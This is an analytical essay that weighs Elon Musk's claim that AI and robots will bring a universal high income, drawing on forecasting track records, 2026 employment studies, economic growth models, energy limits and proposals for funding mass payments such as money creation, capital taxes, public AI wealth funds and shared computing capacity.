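Self-driving taxis did arrive. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 577 autonomous cars in Texas in May 2026, almost 14 times as many as Tesla. So Musk was right that the technology was possible, but wrong about when it would come and which company would lead. A list of failures chosen by a critic can't show how often he is right, but all four forecasts in the table erred in the same direction. This is strong evidence against the date of 2036, but much weaker evidence against a prediction with no date.

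Musk also gains if investors believe him. His fortune passed $1.1 trillion when SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, and Rogelberg reports that Musk told Diamandis the number just represents his share of companies he built. Those shares are worth more when investors expect more from his robots, even before a customer has bought one. The pay award that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025 could bring him shares worth about $1 trillion, and one of its targets is delivering a million robots.

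Musk may still be sincere, since someone who expects robots to transform the world has good reason to own a company that makes them. But his confidence is weak evidence for anyone else, and the robots' output and performance are much better evidence.

### What other forecasters expected

Sceptics have done badly on AI lately, though Musk's record might suggest that they are usually right about such predictions. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Todd himself expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it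 had reached 94% by September.

The exception was leaders of AI companies, who had expected slightly too much. Todd's results therefore give most people, but not Musk, a reason to move their forecasts earlier. AI also improves fastest at checkable work such as mathematics, so unexpectedly fast progress there doesn't imply the same in plumbing.

Even specialists who follow the data have trouble keeping up. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about 5 hours for one released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. It was hard to tell in March whether she was right, because the true figure for the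 new model could have been anything from 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from a harder set of tasks.

Longer-range forecasts give much later dates than Musk's. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, asked a panel when AI would beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who assumed this would happen this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

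Both dates are more than a decade after 2036, and neither covers cooks, builders or nurses. However, the panel answered before the results of the summer and autumn, and Todd found that both groups had recently been too cautious, so it seems reasonable to expect the milestone somewhat earlier than they did. Eighteen months of errors are not enough to tell how much earlier, particularly because AI may take a long time to master the last few occupations after it has mastered the rest.

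### Why employers may be slow to use what works

AI researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's economic effects to come slowly even if the technology improves quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that the timing will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

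Suppose an AI can read X-rays better than a hospital's doctors. Before it can work alone, the hospital has to connect it to patient records, decide who is responsible for a missed tumour, persuade an insurer to cover it and perhaps wait for a regulator. Some of this takes years, and a more intelligent AI wouldn't speed up the insurer's legal review. If the doctors stay on to check the AI's work, the hospital may save very little money.

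This argument is strong for the next few years but weaker over decades, because new companies can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from those that don't. A cheap online clinic that had never employed radiologists, for example, wouldn't need to persuade them to accept AI. Law and public opinion could still protect some jobs indefinitely, for instance if voters insisted on human judges.

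### Employment in 2026

If AI were already replacing many workers, it should show in employment figures, probably among young people first, because companies can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. The evidence is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Exposed jobs are those in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service. But the study's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, and the gap among young workers is an exception.

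The Banque de France similarly found, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than elsewhere since late 2022, but the number of people in those occupations hasn't noticeably dropped. This is consistent with employers using AI in place of new recruits rather than present staff. Employment in these occupations could still fall later, because an occupation that stops recruiting will shrink as its members retire.

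Canadian figures suggest that a weak economy, rather than AI, could explain the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were also finding it harder to get jobs with little exposure to AI, such as mostly manual work. Employers often hire fewer beginners of every kind when the economy is weak.

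These studies show that AI had not replaced most workers in exposed jobs by 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about 2036. Many of the figures come from a period when the best AI agents failed nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. A healthy labour market now also doesn't rule out the late collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh describe.

### Signs that machines can do the work

A useful sign that AI can do office work would be employers no longer checking its output. If an accountancy firm filed tax returns that no human had read, and an insurer charged less to cover the AI's mistakes than a human accountant's, both would be risking their own money on the AI's reliability. Another sign would be a high score on a test in which the AI has to work out what a client needs when the client isn't sure.

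Musk promised in October to release a video within a month or two of the Optimus robot doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Even an impressive video would prove little, because a company can film a hundred attempts and publish the best one. A better test would be to put 50 robots in 50 homes they have never seen, have each do the laundry every day for six months, and count how often a person had to step in or replace a robot's hand. In a factory, one could compare how many parts a robot and a person handle without damage in a shift. Repeat orders will also be informative once Tesla sells to other companies, because a company that bought ten robots out of curiosity will buy another thousand only if the first ten saved it money.

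Musk's claim that robots will build robots can be tested by counting the human working hours that go into each robot, including those at mines and parts suppliers. Those hours would have to fall almost to zero before labour stopped limiting the number of robots.

For the employment figures to support Musk's prediction, the decline among young programmers would have to spread to workers of all ages, and then to warehouses, kitchens and building sites. Output would also have to keep rising, because employment and output fall together in a recession.

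## How far could output grow?

Even robots that could do every job would raise output only as fast as they could be built and powered. The world economy has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles output in 23 years. The tenfold growth in ten years that Musk calls "fairly conservative" would require about 26% a year. Economists who study automation disagree about whether growth could be that fast. Much of the disagreement is about bottlenecks, which are inputs or tasks that can't be expanded quickly and so hold up everything that depends on them.

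### Why growth could speed up

A production function is a formula for how much an economy makes from given amounts of labour and capital. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a standard one:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y, L and K again stand for output, labour and capital, and A is the level of technology. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output rises by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Another 23% rise takes twice as many new machines as the first. Investment alone therefore adds less and less output, because the same workers have less use for each extra machine.

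If AI and robots can do what workers do, the country can build labour too. Doubling L and K together doubles output, and the extra output can pay for the next doubling. How fast this goes depends on the cost of an artificial worker, c, and the share of output that the country saves and invests, s. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth passes 30% a year, which they call explosive, if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

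The computing needed to match a human brain costs about $15,000, by one estimate. At that price, investing 20% of output would be enough, and Western countries have often invested that much.

But the $15,000 doesn't include a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial welding robots at about $100,000 each. If every artificial worker needed one, c would be $115,000 and the country would have to invest 83% of its output. With a $10,000 robot, it would have to invest 29%. So explosive growth depends on cheap robots even if there are no bottlenecks.

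Growth could keep accelerating if AI also did the research, because doubling the economy would then double the research effort. New ideas get harder to find, and the US estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use implies that doubling research eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. But twice as many workers and machines, each 25% more productive, would still make 2.5 times as much, so each doubling of the economy would come sooner than the one before.

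Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against placing much confidence in that figure, because it relies on applying economic formulas to conditions nobody has observed.

### How a bottleneck limits growth

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity rises quickly often shrink as a share of the economy, while those that improve slowly take up more of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply this pattern, known as the Baumol effect, to AI and suggest that growth may be limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

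Suppose building a house takes ten workers, nine for construction and one for wiring. Robots then do the construction for free, but only people can do the wiring. If the nine construction workers retrain as electricians, the ten workers can finish ten times as many houses, but no more than that, however many robots they have. If nobody retrains, they finish no more houses than before.

Most of the economy is more flexible than this building site. Architects can design houses with less wiring, and customers can buy something else. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. When it is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as on the building site. When it is 1 or more, making some tasks free would make output unlimited.

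The table shows how much output rises if 90% of the economy's work becomes free and the other 10% gets no easier. The middle column uses a formula from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), and the right-hand column uses one from Erdil and Besiroglu.

| Elasticity of substitution | Nobody moves to the remaining work | Everyone moves to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rise | 10-fold |
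| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

Output can grow at most tenfold if tasks must be done in fixed proportions and everyone retrains, or if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and nobody retrains. Economists don't know what this elasticity is. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but that is for substitution between capital and labour, which is not quite the same. If machines still couldn't do a tenth of the work, a million-fold rise in output would require an elasticity above 0.8, even if everyone retrained.

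Jones and Tonetti also calculate that free software would raise American output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, which is roughly software's share of the economy. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy. If machines did all of it for free, output would rise by 18% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5. Musk's own estimate for superintelligence without robots, 20% to 30%, lies between those figures. He therefore roughly agrees with the more cautious economists about AI without robots, but disagrees with them about how much robots would add.

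### Simulations of automation

*GATE* (2025), a model built by the research institute Epoch AI, simulates a cycle in which investment buys computing power, computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), two of the institute's writers, were surprised by how little automation the model needed to produce rapid growth. Growth could pass 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated, and 30% a year with 50% to 70% automated. When they added obstacles, including hesitant investors and displaced workers who never find another task, growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks.

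The model's dates are much less believable. Its standard settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely, and imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The model also leaves out the need to build robots, because it assumes software alone can replace a worker at any task. That is a serious omission for a test of Musk's argument, which depends on robots.

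History suggests slower change. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the Stanford economist Charles Jones's point that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

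Jones and Tonetti fit their model to this history. If AI continues the past pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In a newer version of that simulation, which Jones presented in May in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), growth reaches 13%. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. No real economy can have infinite income, so the formulas must stop working before then, probably because energy or materials run short.

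Growth is slow at first in these simulations because the last tasks are hard to automate. Jones and Tonetti's examples include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes this, predicting that robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, any tasks that still need a person won't hold back industrial growth.

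That is a good argument about how fast robots could multiply, since a mine needs electricians but not kindergarten teachers. It is a weaker argument about how well people would live, because even if robots mined far more copper, a family would still need someone to sit up with a confused grandfather.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, describes three scenarios in which American output in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy is growing by 15% a year. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios and leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

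Economists generally expect much less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist surveyed expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year up to 2050. The institute also asked about a scenario in which, by 2030, robots can do tasks in any home faster and more reliably than people and can run factories by themselves. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, and their median forecast for growth under it was 3.5% a year. Since the question assumed that the robots work, the economists presumably expect other things, such as slow adoption, regulation or shortages of land, to hold growth back.

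### Nordhaus's tests and Acemoglu's estimate

Sceptics have often relied on an older paper, Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). It sets out what economic statistics should look like if computers were about to make growth accelerate sharply. Productivity growth should be rising, for example, and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* reports that the data contradicted four of the six predictions in the first version of the paper. Nordhaus concluded that no such acceleration was likely before 2100.

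One of his indicators, capital's share of income, has since moved. Jones and Tonetti put it at 33% of American business income in 2000 and 42% in 2023. That is still far from 100%, and other things could have caused the rise. A more basic problem is that the tests might give little warning. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if machines take over the same share of tasks every year, and the tasks depend on one another, most of the growth comes at the end, when machines take over the last tasks holding output back. Ordinary statistics from 2021 are therefore weak evidence of what would happen once robots could do nearly everything.

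Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, calculated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of work it affects by the average cost saving on that work. If AI made 5% of the economy's work 13% cheaper, for instance, productivity would rise by about 0.65%. He estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for total output, a rise of 1.1% to 1.6% over the same ten years.

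The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year. They questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his. Acemoglu also based his estimates of savings on studies of AI as it was in 2024 or earlier, well before agents could complete two freelance projects in five. His method is sound for estimating what a particular tool will add to the economy, but he did not estimate what would happen if machines could do all the work.

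### The million-fold economy

The world economy would have to double about 20 times to become a million times larger, as Musk told Isaacson it could. The table shows how long that would take at different growth rates.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 78 years | 467 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 24 years | 145 years |
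| 30% | 2.6 years | 9 years | 53 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years | 20 years |
| 300% | 6 months | 20 months | 10 years |

China's economy grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its fastest, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. To grow a million-fold in ten years, the world economy would have to quadruple every year. At the tenfold growth per decade that Musk calls conservative, a million-fold increase would take 60 years.

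Energy is a harder limit than time. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight reach the Earth and that humans use 4 × 10^13 watts of energy. By those figures, an economy a million times the size of today's that used as much energy per dollar of output would need about 900 times all the sunlight the planet gets. Their figures are rough. Other common estimates are about 1.7 × 10^17 watts of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere and world energy use closer to 2 × 10^13 watts, so the economy would need a little over 100 times the available sunlight.

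Satellites couldn't solve this by collecting sunlight in space and beaming it down, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. A planet giving off 100 times as much heat must be about three times as hot, measured from absolute zero, which would put the Earth's average temperature above 500°C.

The economy would therefore have to do most of its work in space, as Musk says. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, about 20 million times what a million-fold economy would use, so physics doesn't rule it out. But powering that economy with solar panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity would take a panel area about 140 times Earth's surface. Robots would have to mine the materials and build and launch the panels.

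The alternative is to use far less energy for each dollar of output. If the economy stayed on Earth and used 1% of the sunlight, which is nearly 90 times the energy people use now, energy per dollar would have to fall by a factor of more than 11,000. If it fell 2% a year, that would take over 450 years. Some improvements need no extra energy, since a good film takes no more electricity to show than a bad one. But the Baumol effect makes it harder for most growth to come from such improvements, because people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on things that become very cheap.

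Much smaller increases would fit on Earth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold. They estimate that built-up land, which now covers 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometres, could grow between 10 and 100 times. They conclude that output has room to grow about a hundredfold even if nobody learns to use energy or land more efficiently.

### How fast robots could copy themselves

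Musk's closed loop of robots building robots could in principle double its output in about a year, according to the article series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The series uses American government tables of what each industry buys from every other, such as how much steel goes into machine tools and how many machine tools go into steel mills. From these it calculates how quickly all the equipment together could produce a copy of itself if robots did the work and there were no other new technology.

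A simple calculation shows how different assumptions can lengthen that year. Suppose a robot works 4,000 hours a year, and making another one takes 4,000 hours of robot work, including its share of the work of building new mines, factories and power stations. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Time for the number of robots to double |
|---|---|
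| Robots do nothing but make more robots | 1 year |
| New factories take another two years to open | 1.8 years |
| Robots spend half their time making things for people | 2.7 years |
| Each new robot takes 8,000 hours of work, not 4,000 | 4.2 years |
| A fifth of the robots and their equipment wears out each year | 21 years |

With all five assumptions, the number of robots would grow barely faster than the world economy does now. The last row is pessimistic, because factories last much longer than five years. But it shows that durable hands matter for growth as well as for the price of a robot, since robots that spend most of their time replacing worn-out robots add little to the total.

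Electricity would be the tightest limit at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that present power sources, such as solar farms, take about a year to produce as much energy as went into making them. Even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate would be only about 30% higher, because machine tools and steel would then become the bottleneck.

Raw metal for the robots themselves is a smaller problem. A billion robots of 60 kilograms each would weigh 60 million tonnes, about 3% of the steel the world makes in a year. Specialised parts are scarcer. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that the current supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, exact movement, would limit production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times as many as companies make now. Suppliers can expand, but they need to build new factories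 first.

Output might rise a great deal before robots are ready. *The industrial explosion* suggests that AI could direct human workers, making each about twice as productive and their organisations three times as effective, while people who lose office jobs move into manual work and double the number of manual workers. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. The three factors are guesses, and twice as many builders would also need twice as many tools and sites. Still, better management could produce a lot of growth without robots.

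### What a high income for everyone would take

World output is now about $15,000 a year per person. Raising that to about $90,000, roughly the American average, would take a sixfold increase. Raising it enough for everyone to live like a successful surgeon, on perhaps $450,000 a year, would take a thirtyfold increase. Both are far smaller than a millionfold increase. At today's energy use per dollar, a thirtyfold increase would need about 0.3% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

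| Growth per year | Time to grow sixfold | Time to grow thirtyfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 61 years | 115 years |
| 15% | 13 years | 24 years |
| 30% | 7 years | 13 years |

These times assume that the population stays the same and everyone gets an equal share. They are also somewhat too short, because not all output can be consumed. A country that invests half of what it makes in new robots has only half left for its people.

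Machines wouldn't have to do every job. If they did 90% of the work for free and people moved to the other 10%, output would rise at least tenfold, even if every kind of work were still needed in the same proportions. That is more than enough for the American average. Reaching that level by 2036 would take growth of about 20% a year, which is faster than China's economy grew at its peak and faster than growth in the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe for 2030.

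## How a universal high income could be paid for

Even if output grew enough to make everyone rich, people without wages would still need a way to get their share. On 21 June 2026 Musk proposed on X that the US Treasury "send money directly to the people", because he expects an economy run by AI to face deflation. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* reports that even people who like his ideas have looked for an amount or a source of funding and found neither.

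When Zanny Minton Beddoes objected in July that simply issuing cheques would cause inflation, Musk replied that the government could "create money in the database". He said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that prices would still fall as long as output grew faster than the money supply.

### When new money raises prices

Economists describe the link between money and prices with an equation:

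MV = PY

M is the amount of money, V is how many times a year people spend the average dollar, P is the average price and Y is output. Each side equals total spending in a year.

In an imaginary village, the residents have $1,000 between them and spend each dollar ten times a year. Their $10,000 of spending buys the 10,000 loaves the village bakes, at $1 each. The council then doubles everyone's money. If robots have also doubled output to 20,000 loaves, the villagers spend $20,000 on them and a loaf still costs $1. If output has risen by only 5%, to 10,500 loaves, the same $20,000 of spending raises the price to about $1.90.

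Musk is therefore right that a government can issue a lot of money without inflation if output rises just as much. But he told Minton Beddoes that inflation is simply the ratio of money to goods and services, which leaves out V. If villagers expect cheaper bread next month and put off buying it, prices fall even though the council has changed nothing.

His forecast of deflation also depends on how much money governments create. He told Nikhil Kamath in November 2025 that they won't be able to increase the money supply as fast as output grows (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But a government that can create money in a database can create as much as it likes. If output doubled and prices halved, it would be because the authorities had chosen not to issue more money or had misjudged how much to issue.

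Prices were 3.6% higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Federal debt surpasses size of economy for first time* (Inland News Today, 2026). Many economists expect AI to slow the increase, but prices would still rise.

The equation also gives a rough limit on how much a government could pay out this way. Americans hold about $23 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar forms. If V doesn't change, that sum can grow no faster than output without raising prices. The first row of the table uses the third-quarter 2026 growth rate from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits* (2026).

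| Growth in output over a year | New money that leaves prices unchanged | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3%, the latest annual rate | $1 trillion | $2,900 |
| 26%, enough for tenfold growth in ten years | $6 trillion | $17,600 |
| 100% | $23 trillion | $68,000 |

So even if output doubled in a single year, new money could not fund payments of $100,000 to everyone without causing inflation. If the economy grew 26% a year, the payments could grow with it and would pass $100,000 in the ninth year. But if growth then fell back to 3%, the payments would have to drop to about $16,000. These figures are generous, because they assume that banks, which now create most new money by lending, would create none.

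### Rents and debts

Some prices can change a lot even when the average price stays the same. Suppose people always spend 20% of their money on rent in places where nobody can build more homes. If money and output both double, total spending doubles, and so do those rents. For the average price to stay the same, everything else has to become about 16% cheaper. Someone living there on a fixed government cheque would pay twice as much rent, though less for other things such as furniture.

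Debts are fixed in dollars too. Fortune's *U.S. debt now equals the whole economy* (2026) puts both the federal debt and American GDP at about $32 trillion. Musk expects AI and robots to solve the debt problem, but growth would shrink the debt relative to GDP only if more money also circulated. If output doubled while M and V stayed the same, prices would halve, and GDP in dollars would still be $32 trillion, no larger relative to the debt. Taxpayers would also be repaying the debt with dollars that each bought twice as much.

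### Paying people in money that is about to disappear

A universal high income paid in dollars works only while people accept dollars. Musk partly conceded this to Minton Beddoes, saying that people will need money "between now and then". On this view, people will need the cheques only until goods are free.

Whether that can work depends on how money ends. If enough people believed Musk's forecast about money, they could cause the inflation that he says won't happen. Suppose everyone believed that dollars would be useless from 1 January 2036. Nobody selling a home in December 2035 would accept them, because there would be almost no time left to spend them. Sellers in November would foresee this and refuse them too, and the refusals could spread back over months or years. Meanwhile, people holding dollars would rush to exchange them for land or gold, so V would soar, and prices would rise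 with it.

Countries have retired currencies smoothly before. Italians kept accepting lire in the last weeks of 2001 because banks would exchange them for euros, but Musk's plan includes nothing that people could exchange their dollars for.

Money could disappear gradually if goods became free one at a time, perhaps bread in 2031 and furniture in 2033. Dollars would keep their value as long as they bought something scarce, and the government could reduce its payments as fewer things had a price. But the transition would never end if some things, such as seaside homes, always had a price. A transition period therefore reconciles Musk's predictions of a high income and an end to money only if scarcity ends. If it doesn't, a high income may still be possible, but people will receive it in money indefinitely.

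### What $100,000 each would cost

The United States has about 340 million residents, so paying each of them $100,000 a year would cost $34 trillion. The table compares this with the size of the economy at today's prices. It also shows the cost of paying each resident $450,000, roughly what a successful surgeon earns.

| Size of the economy | GDP | Cost of $100,000 each | Cost of $450,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
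| Now | $32 trillion | 106% of GDP | 478% |
| After doubling | $64 trillion | 53% | 239% |
| After growing tenfold | $320 trillion | 11% | 48% |

The smaller payment would cost more than the entire US GDP today. If GDP doubled, the payment would still take about half of it, on top of what governments already spend. Federal, state and local taxes now total roughly a quarter of US GDP, and even in Denmark taxes are less than half of GDP.

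After tenfold growth, the payment would take a share of output well below what rich countries already raise in tax. It would also look less generous beside average output of about $940,000 per person. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected annual growth of 2.5%, and at that rate tenfold growth would take 93 years.

Paying $100,000 to everyone in the world would cost about $800 trillion, nearly seven times the world's annual output. Each country's tax system covers only its own territory and citizens, so a worldwide payment would also need a kind of international agreement that governments have not yet attempted.

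### Taxes on owners, land and machines

There are several ways to raise the money or to share the machines' output directly. They differ in whose consent they require and what they offer people in countries without AI companies or robot factories.

| Method | Who has to agree | People in other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing money | Congress and the Federal Reserve, the central bank | Their governments can issue their own currency, but foreign robot owners may not want it |
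| Taxing capital, land or computing power | Congress, and other governments if owners can move | They get nothing unless a treaty shares the revenue |
| Public ownership fund | Companies that donate shares, or Congress and the courts if the government takes them | Their governments can buy foreign shares if they have the money |
| Shares of computing capacity | AI companies, or a government that compels them | They can use the capacity online if the country that hosts it allows this |

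A tax on capital income would raise too little today to fund the $100,000 payment. If owners of capital receive about 40% of GDP, their income is $13 trillion a year, and taking all of it would give each resident about $38,000. A tax that high would also leave owners no reason to invest. If the economy doubled and their share rose to 60%, the payment would take 89% of their income. If the economy grew tenfold and wages almost vanished, it would take 11%.

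The tax therefore becomes easier as machines take over, and is hardest when many people have lost their wages but output has not yet grown much. A government could start with smaller payments to people who have lost their jobs. Rogelberg's *Despite his new trillionaire status* (2026) reports that the British investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the Financial Times that some form of basic income might ease the transition for workers in industries that disappear.

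Owners may resist a tax. Rogelberg also quotes economist Ioana Marinescu, who worries that people who benefit from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems. She points out that nobody yet knows exactly who will win. This is a good argument for passing a tax early, while many future winners might still want protection in case they lose.

Musk told Minton Beddoes that he expects to pay many trillions of dollars in tax and is fine with that. He is the richest person in the world, but his entire fortune of about $1.1 trillion would give each American only a single payment of roughly $3,200. A permanent income would therefore need revenue from the whole stock of machines rather than from a few famous owners.

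Sam Altman proposed a broader tax in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Altman estimated that after ten years this could give every American adult about $13,500 a year. The land tax would be harder to avoid than the company tax, because land can't be moved abroad the way a robot factory can. It would also raise more if land prices rose as other goods became cheap.

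A tax on computing power would be hard to evade because a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, which makes it hard to hide. But a company could build its next data centre abroad, and the tax would raise the cost of all computing, including for cancer research. International agreements to stop such moves are difficult. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, but American companies later won an exemption from much of it.

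### Public ownership

Since 1982 Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children, from a fund built from oil revenue. A 1976 constitutional amendment requires the state to put at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into the fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. The dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, and was $1,000 in 2025.

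Alaska's Permanent Fund holds more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or more than $100,000 each. State law allows the government to withdraw about 5% of the fund's value a year, which would be more than $5,000 per resident, but much of that now goes to schools and other services. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend paid to residents roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators could decide its size annually, so residents have no guaranteed income from the fund.

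Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed something similar for AI, a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). The fund would pay dividends and support housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) gives its expected value as $7 trillion.

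If that fund paid out 5% a year, each American would get about $1,000, which is what Alaskans received in 2025. To pay $100,000 each at the same rate, it would need $680 trillion, nearly 100 times as much. The companies might become that valuable if robots transformed the economy, but the fund could not provide a high income before then.

Political support is broad. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) reports a survey in which 69% of Americans favoured making AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, who used to direct AI policy at the White House, opposes Sanders's bill but acknowledges that it appeals even to conservatives. The courts may be a bigger obstacle. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) cites a congressional report that warned the transfer could face constitutional challenges.

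Donald Trump and OpenAI have favoured a voluntary version, in which AI companies would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Industry sources cited by Fortune (2026) guess that the stake might be 1% to 5%. Such a stake would pay each American $20 to $100 a year, based on the valuation behind Sanders's figure. If the earnings went into the general Treasury, Congress would have to approve any payments, and PYMNTS expects Republicans to prefer income tax cuts.

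Owning shares would also give a government a reason to protect the companies it regulates. If a safety rule reduced AI profits by a fifth, every voter's dividend might fall. According to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026), this is part of the attraction for Anthropic and OpenAI, which may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Cameron adds that AI companies are very different from the industries behind funds like Norway's and Alaska's. One difference is that an oil field can't relocate when a government claims part of it.

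Ownership is nevertheless the most promising method for countries without AI companies. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so Norwegians will benefit if American robot makers prosper. Bangladesh would need savings to do the same, and it would have to buy the shares before they became expensive.

### Shares of computing capacity

Altman used to advocate a basic income, but in April 2026 he told The Atlantic that he now favours "collective ownership", Rogelberg reports. He had suggested one form of it on the All-In podcast in May 2024, when he wondered whether people might receive "universal basic compute" instead of dollars. Each person would get a share of the computing capacity that runs a future AI model, which they could use, sell, or donate to something like cancer research.

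People who didn't need their slice of computing capacity would sell it, so its value to them would depend on the market price. Suppose AI companies rented out $1 trillion of computing a year and the public received half the capacity. Each American's slice would be worth about $1,500 a year. If better chips then made computing 90% cheaper and demand didn't grow, it would be worth $150. People would gain from cheaper AI services, but that wouldn't give them cash for expenses such as rent.

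Altman's idea would also give people some influence over what AI does, because they could refuse to sell their slice to a company they disliked. But if people could also sell their slices for future years, a few buyers might soon own most of them.

Computing power is easier to share across borders than cash. A company with a data centre in Texas could give someone in Dhaka a share of its computing power over the internet, without needing anything from the Bangladeshi government. The American government could still block this. Minton Beddoes noted in her interview with Musk that officials had already used the threat of export controls to prevent the wide release of Anthropic's Mythos model.

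### What trials of cash payments found

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped fund, ran one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash. From late 2020 to late 2023, it paid $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. It chose them at random and compared them with 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month. Average household income at the start was about $30,000, so the larger payment raised it by roughly 40%.

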